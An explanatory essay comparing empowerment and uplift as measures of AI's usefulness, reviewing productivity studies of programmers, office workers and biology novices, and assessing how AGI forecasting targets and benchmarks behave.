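Uplift measures what people achieve, while empowerment is a mathematical measure of what they could achieve. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in *Empowerment* (2005) as a general-purpose goal for artificial agents, so that designers wouldn't have to write a new one for every situation. A later introduction to the subject by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), also titled *Empowerment*, explains the idea with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open, because it keeps an option available.

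For an agent in a situation s, the formula is:

empowerment(s) = the maximum, over all p(a), of I(A; S′)

Here A is the agent's action, or a whole sequence of actions. S′ is the state of the world afterwards, as far as the agent can perceive it. The term p(a) describes how often the agent would choose each action. I(A; S′) is the mutual information between the two, meaning how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the result. Its unit is the bit, the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Mutual information is a difference between two uncertainties:

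I(A; S′) = uncertainty about S′ − uncertainty about S′ once A is known

If every action has a definite result, knowing the action leaves no uncertainty about the result, so the second term is zero. The first term is largest, at log₂ N, when the agent makes all N distinguishable results equally likely. Four results therefore give 2 bits, and 16 give 4 bits.

For example, a working lift gives a passenger 2 bits of empowerment in a building with four floors and 4 bits in one with 16. Sixteen buttons in a building with four floors still give only 2 bits, because several buttons lead to the same floor. If the lift ignores the buttons and stops at a random floor, the passenger has zero bits, even though they could end up on any floor. This version of empowerment therefore does not count luck, unlike a test based on making $1 million.

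Bits can't be read as ratios of output, because each extra bit doubles the number of options. Going from 2 bits to 4 means four times as many options. The number of bits also depends on how far ahead the calculation looks and which results it counts. Someone who makes four two-way choices can reach up to 16 different results, or 4 bits, but only up to 4 results, or 2 bits, if the calculation stops after two choices. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) chooses which results to count with a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future the agent wants to control. A sensor for the bookkeeper would include her clients' accounts and leave out the arrangement of her pens.

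Empowerment does not depend on what people do, because its formula takes a maximum. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) stresses that this maximum scores a situation and doesn't predict behaviour. A passenger who only visits the third floor has as much empowerment as one who visits every floor. Formal empowerment therefore resembles a capability-based definition of AGI and differs from uplift, which depends on use.

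People can also have options they don't know about. *Active Inference* (2026) separates objective empowerment, the control an agent could have, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. Someone who thinks ChatGPT is a search engine might gain a lot of objective empowerment from it but little subjective empowerment. Both kinds are hard to calculate, and according to *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021), researchers often have to approximate the value. A realistic list of everything a bookkeeper could do in a year would be too long to write out.

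### Training an assistant to increase a person's options

Empowerment has been more useful as a training goal than as a way to score people's lives. An AI assistant usually has to guess what its user wants, and it may guess wrong. *AvE* (2020) proposes an assistant that increases the user's ability to affect their surroundings instead of guessing. For example, an assistant that can't tell where someone is heading might clear obstacles from their path instead of carrying them somewhere. *AvE* reports success with human users, the first for this approach as far as its authors knew.

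A person's empowerment is hard to compute, so an AI assistant needs a substitute to train on. One early substitute was how widely the end results of simulated random behaviour varied. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) replaced this with a method that learns which future states a person's current action suggests they may want to reach. The method then trains the assistant to increase the person's influence over those states, without modelling their preferences.

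*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to writing and programming. A language model estimates the probability of each possible continuation of a person's text, and the assistant is trained on the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, a stretch of standard code in which each word has a probability of 99% could run to 68 words, because 0.99⁶⁸ is just over 0.5. If the next word could be any of several, each with a probability of 30%, the assistant stops immediately and leaves the choice to the person.

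Many people would want an assistant like that, but a high score in bits doesn't prove that it is helping. Sixteen identical empty floors give a passenger 4 bits, while a building with a home, a school, a workplace and a hospital on its four floors gives only 2. Salge and colleagues would answer that people can't know in advance which options they will need, so it makes sense to keep many open. That is a good reason to keep a tool one might need later, but a poor reason to prefer the empty floors. A sensor for the things that matter would fix the example, and so would counting only the states that people want to reach. But both require someone to decide, or a model to learn, what is worth having, and part of the measure's original appeal was that it works without any particular goal.

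Increasing one person's options can also reduce another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) trained an assistant to maximise a simulated user's empowerment while a simulated bystander acted in the same environment. The bystander could end up with less empowerment than under a different assistant used for comparison. The bystander didn't adapt as a real person might, so the result shows that the problem can arise, but not how common or severe it would be. Uplift also leaves out losses to other people. If the bookkeeper's twenty new clients used to employ two other bookkeepers, her uplift of 3 is real but leaves out what those two lost.

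*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes that an AI should pursue a fair aggregate of power across everyone it affects and over time. A simple total would let one person's large gain offset another's loss, so the formula has to specify how much inequality to accept. Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about that, and measuring power in bits doesn't settle it.

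### The spreadsheet objection

A spreadsheet also multiplies what a person can do. It may have improved on a bookkeeper's paper ledger more than AI improves on a bookkeeper's tools today, but nobody calls a spreadsheet AGI. AI's gains are hard to judge without comparing them with those from other tools. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers receive much of the value, and suggests it could also have asked what people's internet access or calendar system is worth to them.

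A defender of an empowerment-based definition could set a threshold so high that it tests for breadth without listing any abilities. Amdahl's law supports this up to a point, because speeding up the work a person already did by a factor of S requires AI to accelerate at least 1 − 1/S of that work. A 20-fold speed-up would require at least 95%. A spreadsheet could never achieve that for a teacher or a lawyer, who spend little of their time calculating.

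A 20-fold threshold doesn't work for jobs that consist of one narrow task. Before electronic computers, people were employed to do arithmetic all day, and a cheap calculator would have given them more than a 20-fold gain. The threshold would therefore have to apply across many occupations, which changes what the definition describes. If AI accelerates at least 95% of nearly everyone's work, people spend most of their effort on the last few per cent, and the system is getting close to the one described in OpenAI's Charter.

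Measuring value instead of speed on old tasks would make it easier for a narrow tool to pass the threshold. In Kwa's square-root model, AI that helped with only half of a job would reach a 20-fold gain in value by increasing output in that half 400 times (√400 = 20). A ratio also can't give a meaningful measure when the baseline is zero. A dictionary gives someone who can't read Japanese an infinite uplift in translating a menu, so a threshold would need a rule for things that people couldn't do at all before.

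The baseline also needs a fixed date. If it moved along with ordinary tools, it would eventually include today's AI, and an unchanged system would stop being AGI simply because everyone had it. But if the baseline stayed at the tools of 2020, say, researchers would eventually struggle to find anyone who still worked that way.

A threshold in bits has similar problems, because the number of bits depends on how far ahead the calculation goes and which results it counts. Some safety rules are based on how much an AI helps someone do one particular kind of harm, which avoids the question of AGI. For AGI, uplift is more useful as a description of what a system does for particular people, measured against a stated baseline, than as a threshold that a system crosses once.

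## How much more do people get done with AI so far?

Most careful measurements of how much more people get done with AI are of programmers, who took up AI early and whose tools record each step of their work. In one trial, experienced programmers were slower with AI. At one company, programmers set out to double the amount of code they submitted and did so within ten months. Increases in code produce much smaller increases in finished software. For other occupations, the evidence is mostly about older chatbots.

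### Programmers working on their own projects

Early trials gave programmers a small exercise. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) asked programmers to write a simple web server as quickly as they could. Those using GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they typed, were 56% faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) objects that most programming is nothing like this exercise, and that the model's training data probably included many similar servers.

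For METR's 2025 trial, Becker and colleagues instead tested AI on real work. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks that their projects needed, averaging about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available between February and June 2025. Tasks where AI was allowed took 19% longer than tasks without it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. This is an uplift of 0.84 as a ratio of speeds.

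Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine learning experts predicted larger savings, of 39% and 38%. The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, so their mistake was specifically about AI's effect on their speed.

Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown. One was over-optimism, since the developers were free to ignore the AI and could have avoided most of the slowdown by using it only where it helped. The developers also knew their projects so well that the AI had little to add. The projects were large and old, averaging more than a million lines of code. The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. With only 16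 people, the trial was too small to test these explanations separately. Becker and colleagues thought that developers working on small new projects or unfamiliar code might well see large gains.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can edit several files and run tests by themselves. The trial included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI cut the time per task by 18%, an uplift of 1.22. For the 47 new developers, it cut the time by only 4%, an uplift of 1.04. Both confidence intervals include the possibility of no effect.

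These estimates are probably too low because developers held back some of their tasks. One told METR they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, so the trial lost tasks that AI would have sped up tenfold. Developers also worked on other things while an agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

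### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a 28-month study of a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer gave the engineers twelve months to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues review before merging it into the main version. The company did not limit how much AI its staff could use, and during the study Anthropic released three new models, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

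He and colleagues had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many. That figure includes everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed in the same months. The result depends a lot on how strictly they did this:

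| Comparison | Uplift in pull requests |
|---|---|
| The average developer in early 2025 and in April 2026 | 2.09 |
| Each developer before and after starting to use AI, at April 2026 levels of use | 1.72 |
| The same, after removing changes that affected everyone in a given month | 1.46 |
| Average effect since starting, compared only with developers who had not yet started | 1.14 or 1.18, depending on the method |

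He and colleagues take 1.46 as their main estimate. Neither figure in the last row is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. They think the methods behind that row understate an effect that grows with use, because those methods treat the steep rise of early 2026 as a general change over time instead of an effect of AI. But the company did not assign AI at random, so something other than AI may have caused part of the rise.

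The gain grew with use. Pull requests rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and had roughly doubled after nine months. This could be because people learn to use the tools, because the models improved, or because busy developers use more AI. He and colleagues tried to measure the effect of each new model, but an invented release date in August 2025, a month without a release, appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. They concluded that they could not separate the effect of better models from that of growing use.

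Pull requests were also the company's official target, so developers had a reason to inflate the number, for example by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They don't seem to have done so, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests overall. Developers worked about one extra day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure how valuable the additional code was.

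The extra code also needed review, and the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. It is reassuring that developers did not undo merged changes more often than before, but mistakes can take a long time to surface. Part of the measured uplift may therefore come from less careful checking, and it's too early to know what problems that will cause.

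AI spending rose much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code grew from $42 to $856 per developer, about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer grew 1.7-fold. Few companies offer staff unlimited AI, so He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. As Becker and colleagues had expected, newer code benefited more. AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022. The 12% gain in older projects was too small to distinguish from chance.

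### From code written to software used

Merging a change is still several steps away from giving anybody a better program. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured what happens along the way, using public activity by more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest website for hosting code, together with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. They compared three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests the next lines of code, interactive agents edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents take a task and return with finished changes. A developer who had adopted all three produced far more code but only slightly more finished software:

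| Stage | What it is | Output compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | the text of the program | 17.3 times |
| Files | documents that the lines belong to | 3.9 times |
| Commits | saved bundles of related changes | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | proposals to merge changes | 2.5 times |
| Projects | separate programs the developer worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | versions packaged for users | 1.3 times |

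At each stage, somebody has to combine what the previous stage produced into something larger, which is a different kind of work. They have to fit the lines together correctly, choose which changes belong together, review them, decide what the program should do, and judge when it is ready for users. AI that writes code faster doesn't necessarily help with any of that. When it doesn't, the additional code waits for a person, or the developer throws it away.

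Demirer and colleagues describe each stage with an equation. If output at the previous stage grows by a factor of A while human effort at this stage stays the same, then:

gain at this stage = (θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ))^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ is the extent to which this stage relies on the output of the previous one and not on new effort. σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one can make up for a lack of the other. A high σ would mean that plenty of code could replace careful review. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which is low and gives ρ = −3.

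Suppose that θ is 0.5. Doubling the code then multiplies output at the next stage by 1.21, since (0.5 × 1/8 + 0.5)^(−1/3) = 1.21. Ten times as much code multiplies it by 1.26, and so does an unlimited amount. If the stage after that is similar, the 1.26 shrinks to 1.10. At σ = 0.5 the equation becomes Amdahl's formula for the overall speed-up, and the limit for θ = 0.5 would be 2. Gains in software therefore shrink more than Amdahl's law would predict from the same share.

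A tool's effect on releases also depends on which stages of the work it helps with. Autocomplete helps only with writing code, which still has to go through every later stage, so it raised lines of code by 228% but releases by only 10%. Interactive agents, which also help prepare changes for review, raised lines by 741% and releases by 20%. A tool that made reviewing or launching software modestly faster could increase releases more than one that wrote ten times as much code.

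Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in Apple's App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, an older site for downloading software. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps attracted almost no users. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data can't distinguish between the two. Some people may also be making apps for themselves, which could be valuable even with a single user.

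Developers chose when to adopt each tool, so Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active a year earlier, before the agents spread. Adopters may still have differed from their matches in ambition. The figures are averages of each person's percentage change, so casual developers count as much as prolific ones. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, although together they produce only 11% more. Less active developers did gain more from AI, so total output probably rose by less than the table suggests.

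The data also leave out private code, such as the software that companies write for their own use. The company that He and colleagues studied had roughly doubled its pull requests, but they didn't measure how much more its customers got. If its gains shrank as much as those on GitHub, its customers would have gotten considerably less than twice as much.

### One engineer and 535,496 lines of code

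Averages can hide much larger individual results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, asked three leading AI models how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change merged into the public code of OpenAI's Codex. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's changes were estimated at more than 24 hours of unaided work. But the estimates come from AI models, and a change merged on one day may include work from earlier days.

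The most striking case is Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, moved its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors that had caused crashes. In May 2026, he supervised about 50 automated workflows of Claude agents for 11 days, with up to 64 agents running at once. By the end, the Rust version passed all of Bun's existing tests on every platform it supports.

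Sumner and Claude spent about three hours agreeing on how to translate typical patterns from one language to the other. He then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. One agent translated each file, and two others checked it for errors without seeing the translator's reasoning. When Sumner found a recurring mistake, he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents wrote the code in about two days, but it had around 1,600 errors that prevented it from running. Even in this project, most of the time went on making the code work.

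Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed about a year. At 250 working days each, that is 750 days of work in 11 days, an uplift of almost 70. Anthropic includes the new version of Bun in Claude Code, so users have already run it. Willison (2026), a programmer, confirmed on his own computer in July that Claude Code included it, when it had no stable release yet.

An uplift anywhere near 70 is unlikely in other work. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and more than a million automatic checks could show whether it did. Someone who designs a new product or negotiates a contract has no comparable specification or checks. Sumner also knew the program better than almost anyone, worked for Anthropic, which had bought Bun, and was using a version of Claude Fable 5 that the public couldn't yet buy. The AI would have cost about $165,000 at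 normal prices.

The baseline is also a guess, and a hypothetical one, since Sumner says Bun would never have had three engineers spend a year on the rewrite. The realistic alternative was to keep fixing bugs one at a time. His uplift therefore resembles the uplift on the personal apps that Cunningham and Whitfill discuss, where the time saved is much greater than the value gained. The rewrite still had value, as the new version fixed 128 bugs and ran 2 to 5% faster. It also introduced 19 known faults, which the team has fixed.

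People also hear about projects like the Bun port because they succeeded. Thousands of engineers have tried ambitious projects with AI, and those who gave up after a week rarely write about it. We can't estimate a general multiplier from the port without knowing how many similar attempts failed. The port does show that one expert with AI can sometimes do in under two weeks what would take a small team a year, if the goal is precise and a computer can check the result.

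### Office and professional work

Researchers have tested AI in customer support, law, consulting, writing and other office work, and with entrepreneurs. Demirer and colleagues cite a review that puts the typical gain in such studies, including those of programmers, at 15 to 50%, or an uplift of 1.15 to 1.5. Most of the studies tested chatbots or autocomplete, so they provide little evidence about agents that can do an entire task. The studies also mostly measured single tasks. An employee who writes a report 30% faster may still wait as long as before for a manager to approve it, which may help explain why most executives in the four-country survey had noticed no effect on productivity.

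Novices tend to gain more from AI than experts do in writing and customer support, as Becker and colleagues and He and colleagues note in their summaries of earlier research. This is probably because a chatbot can give beginners phrases, facts and procedures that experienced colleagues already know. The gap between the best and worst workers narrows as a result, although the best don't necessarily improve.

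This pattern can reverse when the AI is unreliable. He and colleagues point to evidence that people do worse with AI on tasks beyond what the model can handle, and that mainly experienced programmers have the skill to test and correct its output. Novices are less likely to notice a plausible mistake, so the effect on them depends on how often the AI is wrong and how easily they can spot its errors.

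Evidence is mixed on whether experienced programmers gain less from AI. Becker and colleagues found that experts lost time when they used it on code they knew well. On GitHub, less active developers gained more than the most active ones. At the company that He and colleagues studied, junior, senior and the most experienced engineers gained between 27% and 42%, with no statistically significant differences between them. Managers gained 86%. They were experienced, like the developers Becker and colleagues studied, but many had been writing little code until AI let them start again, which probably explains their larger gain.

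How much AI helps may therefore depend more on what a person lacks than on how senior they are. It helps most when it supplies something they lack, such as knowledge, practice or time for routine work, and least when they already have it. This would explain why an expert can lose time on a familiar project but gain a great deal on an unfamiliar one. It remains a hypothesis, since none of these studies randomly assigned people to familiar and unfamiliar work.

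### Novices in a biology laboratory

The largest public trial of AI help with hands-on biology tested whether AI lets people do things they couldn't do before. This matters for safety because AI that taught beginners dangerous laboratory skills would be a risk as well as a help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with minimal laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI chatbots. Everyone worked without human help for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

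The trial mainly measured how many people would complete three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit or harm. On individual tasks, the people with AI usually did somewhat better, but none of the differences was statistically significant for the whole group. On one core task, 69% of the people with AI succeeded, against 55% of those without it.

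Hong and colleagues combined the results for all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore plausibly do anything from cutting the chance of success by about a quarter to raising it to more than two and a half times what it was. The model gives an 86% probability that AI helps. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison. People with AI also got further through the tasks, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

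Over the eight weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it had. Both groups rated YouTube their most useful resource. The developers in METR's first trial, by contrast, kept believing that AI helped them, perhaps because a programmer who finishes a task can't see how long it would have taken without AI, whereas a failed experiment is obvious.

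Hong and colleagues found no sign that people with better reasoning skills, or more experience with biology or AI, benefited more, but they could test this on only one task because too few people completed the others. They used models without the extra filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so those filters can't explain the small effect. The models were from mid-2025, and newer ones might do better. However, part of what participants lacked was manual skill, which text alone may not teach well.

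### How large a multiplier the evidence supports

Converting the results into ratios makes them easier to compare. The brackets give 95% intervals where the researchers calculated them.

| Study | Who | AI used | What increased or fell | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | 16 experts in their own code | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | speed | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| METR | 10 of the same experts | agents of late 2025 | speed | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
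| METR | 47 other developers | agents of late 2025 | speed | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |
| He and colleagues | developers at one company | models up to Claude Opus 4.6 | pull requests | 1.46 (2.09 before adjustment) |
| Demirer and colleagues | over 100,000 GitHub developers | autocomplete and agents, 2022 to 2025 | commits | 2.8 |
| Demirer and colleagues | those who publish releases | the same | releases | 1.3 |
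| Hong and colleagues | 153 laboratory novices | leading models of mid-2025 | chance of success per task | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

There is good evidence that programmers using the agents of late 2025 and early 2026 complete about 1.2 to 1.5 times as much work as they would without AI. The ratio may reach 2 for people who have used the tools for many months on fairly new code, at a company that pays for as much AI as they want. The best available figure for finished software is about 1.3. For office workers using older tools, the ratio is typically 1.15 to 1.5 on individual tasks. People can also get less done with AI, especially when experts use unreliable AI on work they know well.

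None of this evidence supports a general multiplier of 10, let alone the 20-fold threshold that might separate AGI from ordinary software such as spreadsheets. Some individual tasks, such as the Bun port, do reach these figures, but they make up too little of most people's work to raise their overall output that much. The self-reported gains in METR's survey also fit this range better after adjusting for the overestimates that METR found.

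A serious limitation is that the best-designed studies, the trials with random assignment and reliable participation, used models from 2025 or earlier. None of the trials tested GPT-6 Astra or the released version of Claude Fable 5. He and colleagues have more recent data, but they could only observe what developers chose to do. Kwa calculated an uplift of more than 2 for researchers at Anthropic in the spring of 2026 if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but the calculation is based on the company's code output, not a trial.

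Newer models will probably raise the figures for writing code by more than those for finished software. On GitHub, the gain in commits grew from about 40% with autocomplete to 180% with all three generations of tools, while the gain in releases grew only from 10% to 30%. If people still have to do the review and launch, even a much better AI programmer would add little to the amount of finished software. That amount would rise faster if AI took over those later stages too. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI was already reviewing more pull requests than people were by the end of 2025.

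## Which kind of definition works better for forecasting?

Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive range from the end of 2026 to the next century, partly because people use the same name for different events. Forecasts based on capability definitions are the most useful, since testers can check them soon after a system appears. But they are a poor guide to when AI will change jobs or economic growth, which requires separate forecasts of use and effects.

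### How far the date moves

Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of anyone who wants to take part, has two long-running questions about AGI. The easier one is about the first "weakly general" AI system. An older wording, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, sets four conditions that a typical college-educated person could easily meet:

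- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award for chatbots
- score at least 90% on Winograd puzzles, which involve working out what a pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

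A single system must do all of this and be unified enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question.

The harder question is about the "first general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that copies the Metaculus question, sets four conditions. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to identify it as an AI. It must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, using a robot body. It must score at least 90% on interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. It must also average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions, with no subject below 75%. A March 2026 copy of the question, in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, omits the 75% minimum. A model that averaged 93% but got 60% in one subject would therefore meet the exam requirement in that copy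 but not in Manifold's.

In July 2026 the median forecast was August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general system. By late October, the dates on Metaculus were 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030, respectively. The release of GPT-6 Astra in between may explain why both dates moved earlier.

The forecast date for weakly general AI has moved both earlier and later since 2020. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, forecasters in early 2020 expected such a system around 2050, and they later brought the date forward to January 2026. That month passed and the question stayed open. In October 2025 the median on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was October 2027. By June 2026 it had moved to June 2028, even though models had improved quickly in the meantime.

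The conditions may be part of the reason. Read literally, they could exclude nearly every leading model, however good it is at mathematics. Developers train large models on so much web text that it probably includes more than ten SAT exams, and they rarely publish the data. The late October forecast also put about a quarter of the probability on dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some forecasters may not have updated their answers, and others may believe that a system able to meet the conditions already exists but that nobody has put it through all four tests.

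The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much later date for a much more demanding definition. The institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting, in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median forecast is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

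News reports can easily omit that the experts' dates assume AGI will happen at all. The experts gave an 80% chance that it will, and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 if it does, so the overall chance by 2050 is only 40% (0.8 × 0.5). They gave a 75% chance by 2065 on the same condition, so the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate answers.

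In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when every occupation would become fully automatable. The median answers were 2047 and 2116. Both questions are about what machines could do, and because occupations consist of tasks, they describe nearly the same event. The 69-year gap therefore shows how much the wording of a question can affect experts' answers, rather than how long AI will take to spread. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) instead attributes the later date to a requirement for economic deployment as well as capability. The median date for full automation was also 48 years earlier than in the same survey a year before.

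At the other extreme, Sam Altman was forecasting his own future opinion when he said in August 2026, as Infobae reports, that OpenAI would have a system he considers AGI before the end of the year.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Who settles it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | OpenAI has a system he considers AGI | Altman | before the end of 2026 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | one system passes four tests | a demonstration, the developer's statement or a vote of three people | September 2027 |
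| Metaculus, first general AI system | one system passes harder tests, including a robotic one | the same | November 2030 |
| AI Impacts, machine ability | machines do every task better and more cheaply | nobody | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | an affordable system beats top professionals in every office occupation | a majority of the panel | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, full automation | every occupation becomes automatable | nobody | 2116 |

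Some of the spread also comes from who is answering. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compares five groups of experts and finds that all have shortened their estimates in recent years and none is especially reliable.

### Four tests of a forecasting target

A definition can be good philosophy and still be a bad thing to forecast. Four questions help to tell whether a target is useful:

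- Can people agree on whether it has happened?
- Does it happen early enough for anyone to act on it?
- Does it track the consequences people care about?
- Is it hard for an interested party to game?

Altman's forecast fails on agreement because he is the only judge. The Forecasting Research Institute's question will have a clear answer, since someone can count the panel's votes, but the panel members are forecasting their colleagues' opinions. Metaculus accepts a credible statement from a developer that its system meets the conditions. This saves effort, but developers have a lot to gain from making such a statement. The statement has to be about the four tests, so a general announcement that AGI has arrived would not be enough.

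More evidence about AI won't necessarily end disputes about whether AGI has arrived. Aguilera Briones compares "AGI" to what the philosopher Gallie called essentially contested concepts. These are terms from politics, art and morality that competent speakers keep disputing because using them also expresses a value judgement. If the comparison holds, forecasters need a substitute that people can check, and the choice of substitute will always be open to challenge.

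#### Benchmarks

ARC-AGI-3 shows what a benchmark offers a forecaster. Players explore interactive environments without written instructions and have to work out the goal and the rules themselves. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, and the best leading AI model scored about 0.5%. Six months later, the foundation tested Astra. According to the AGI Society, Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model, which is the same for every company, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests.

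If a forecaster had asked in March when an AI system would first score 90%, Astra's result with the adapter would have settled the question, but its result with the standard software would not have. Both results are legitimate. The standard software makes it fairer to compare models from different companies, while the adapter is probably closer to what customers get, since a company can build the same feature into its product. Specifying the software in the question would avoid this dispute, but few people writing a question in March would have thought to do so.

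ARC-AGI-3 does well on timing, because the foundation published a result on the day Astra launched. It tracks consequences much less well, since its best score rose from almost nothing to 62.7% while AI use by American businesses continued to grow gradually. The foundation cautions that a near-perfect score is not proof of AGI. On other tests, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, so a forecaster could have been right about one score and badly wrong about the other.

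Forecasters also face a tradeoff between tests whose results are easy to agree on and tests that are hard to game. Anyone can check a score on a fixed, published test, but developers can train for that test. Tests without published questions, such as the battery by Hendrycks and colleagues or Andrew Ng's work assignment, avoid this problem, but a forecaster in 2026 can't know which questions or tasks a grader will choose in 2029.

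Old benchmarks cause a different problem, because a system counts only if somebody has built it and tried it on every part of the test. Companies have little reason to build an AI that passes for human for two hours or assembles a toy Ferrari. A reader's comment under *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post by a group of forecasters, points out that judges might still be able to tell an AI from a human long after it had transformed the economy. An AI could also pass the test but have little economic effect because of regulation or high costs.

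#### Economic results

Unlike benchmarks, growth figures measure consequences directly and are hard to fake on a world scale, but they arrive late and don't identify the system responsible. They would also miss some forms of AGI. On Metaculus, the median forecast for average growth in the world economy five years after AGI is 7.4% a year, and the middle half of the forecasts runs from 3.4% to 11.6%. These forecasters therefore think it more likely than not that growth would still be below Satya Nadella's benchmark of 10% at that point. Only 35 people had answered, so this is a rough indication.

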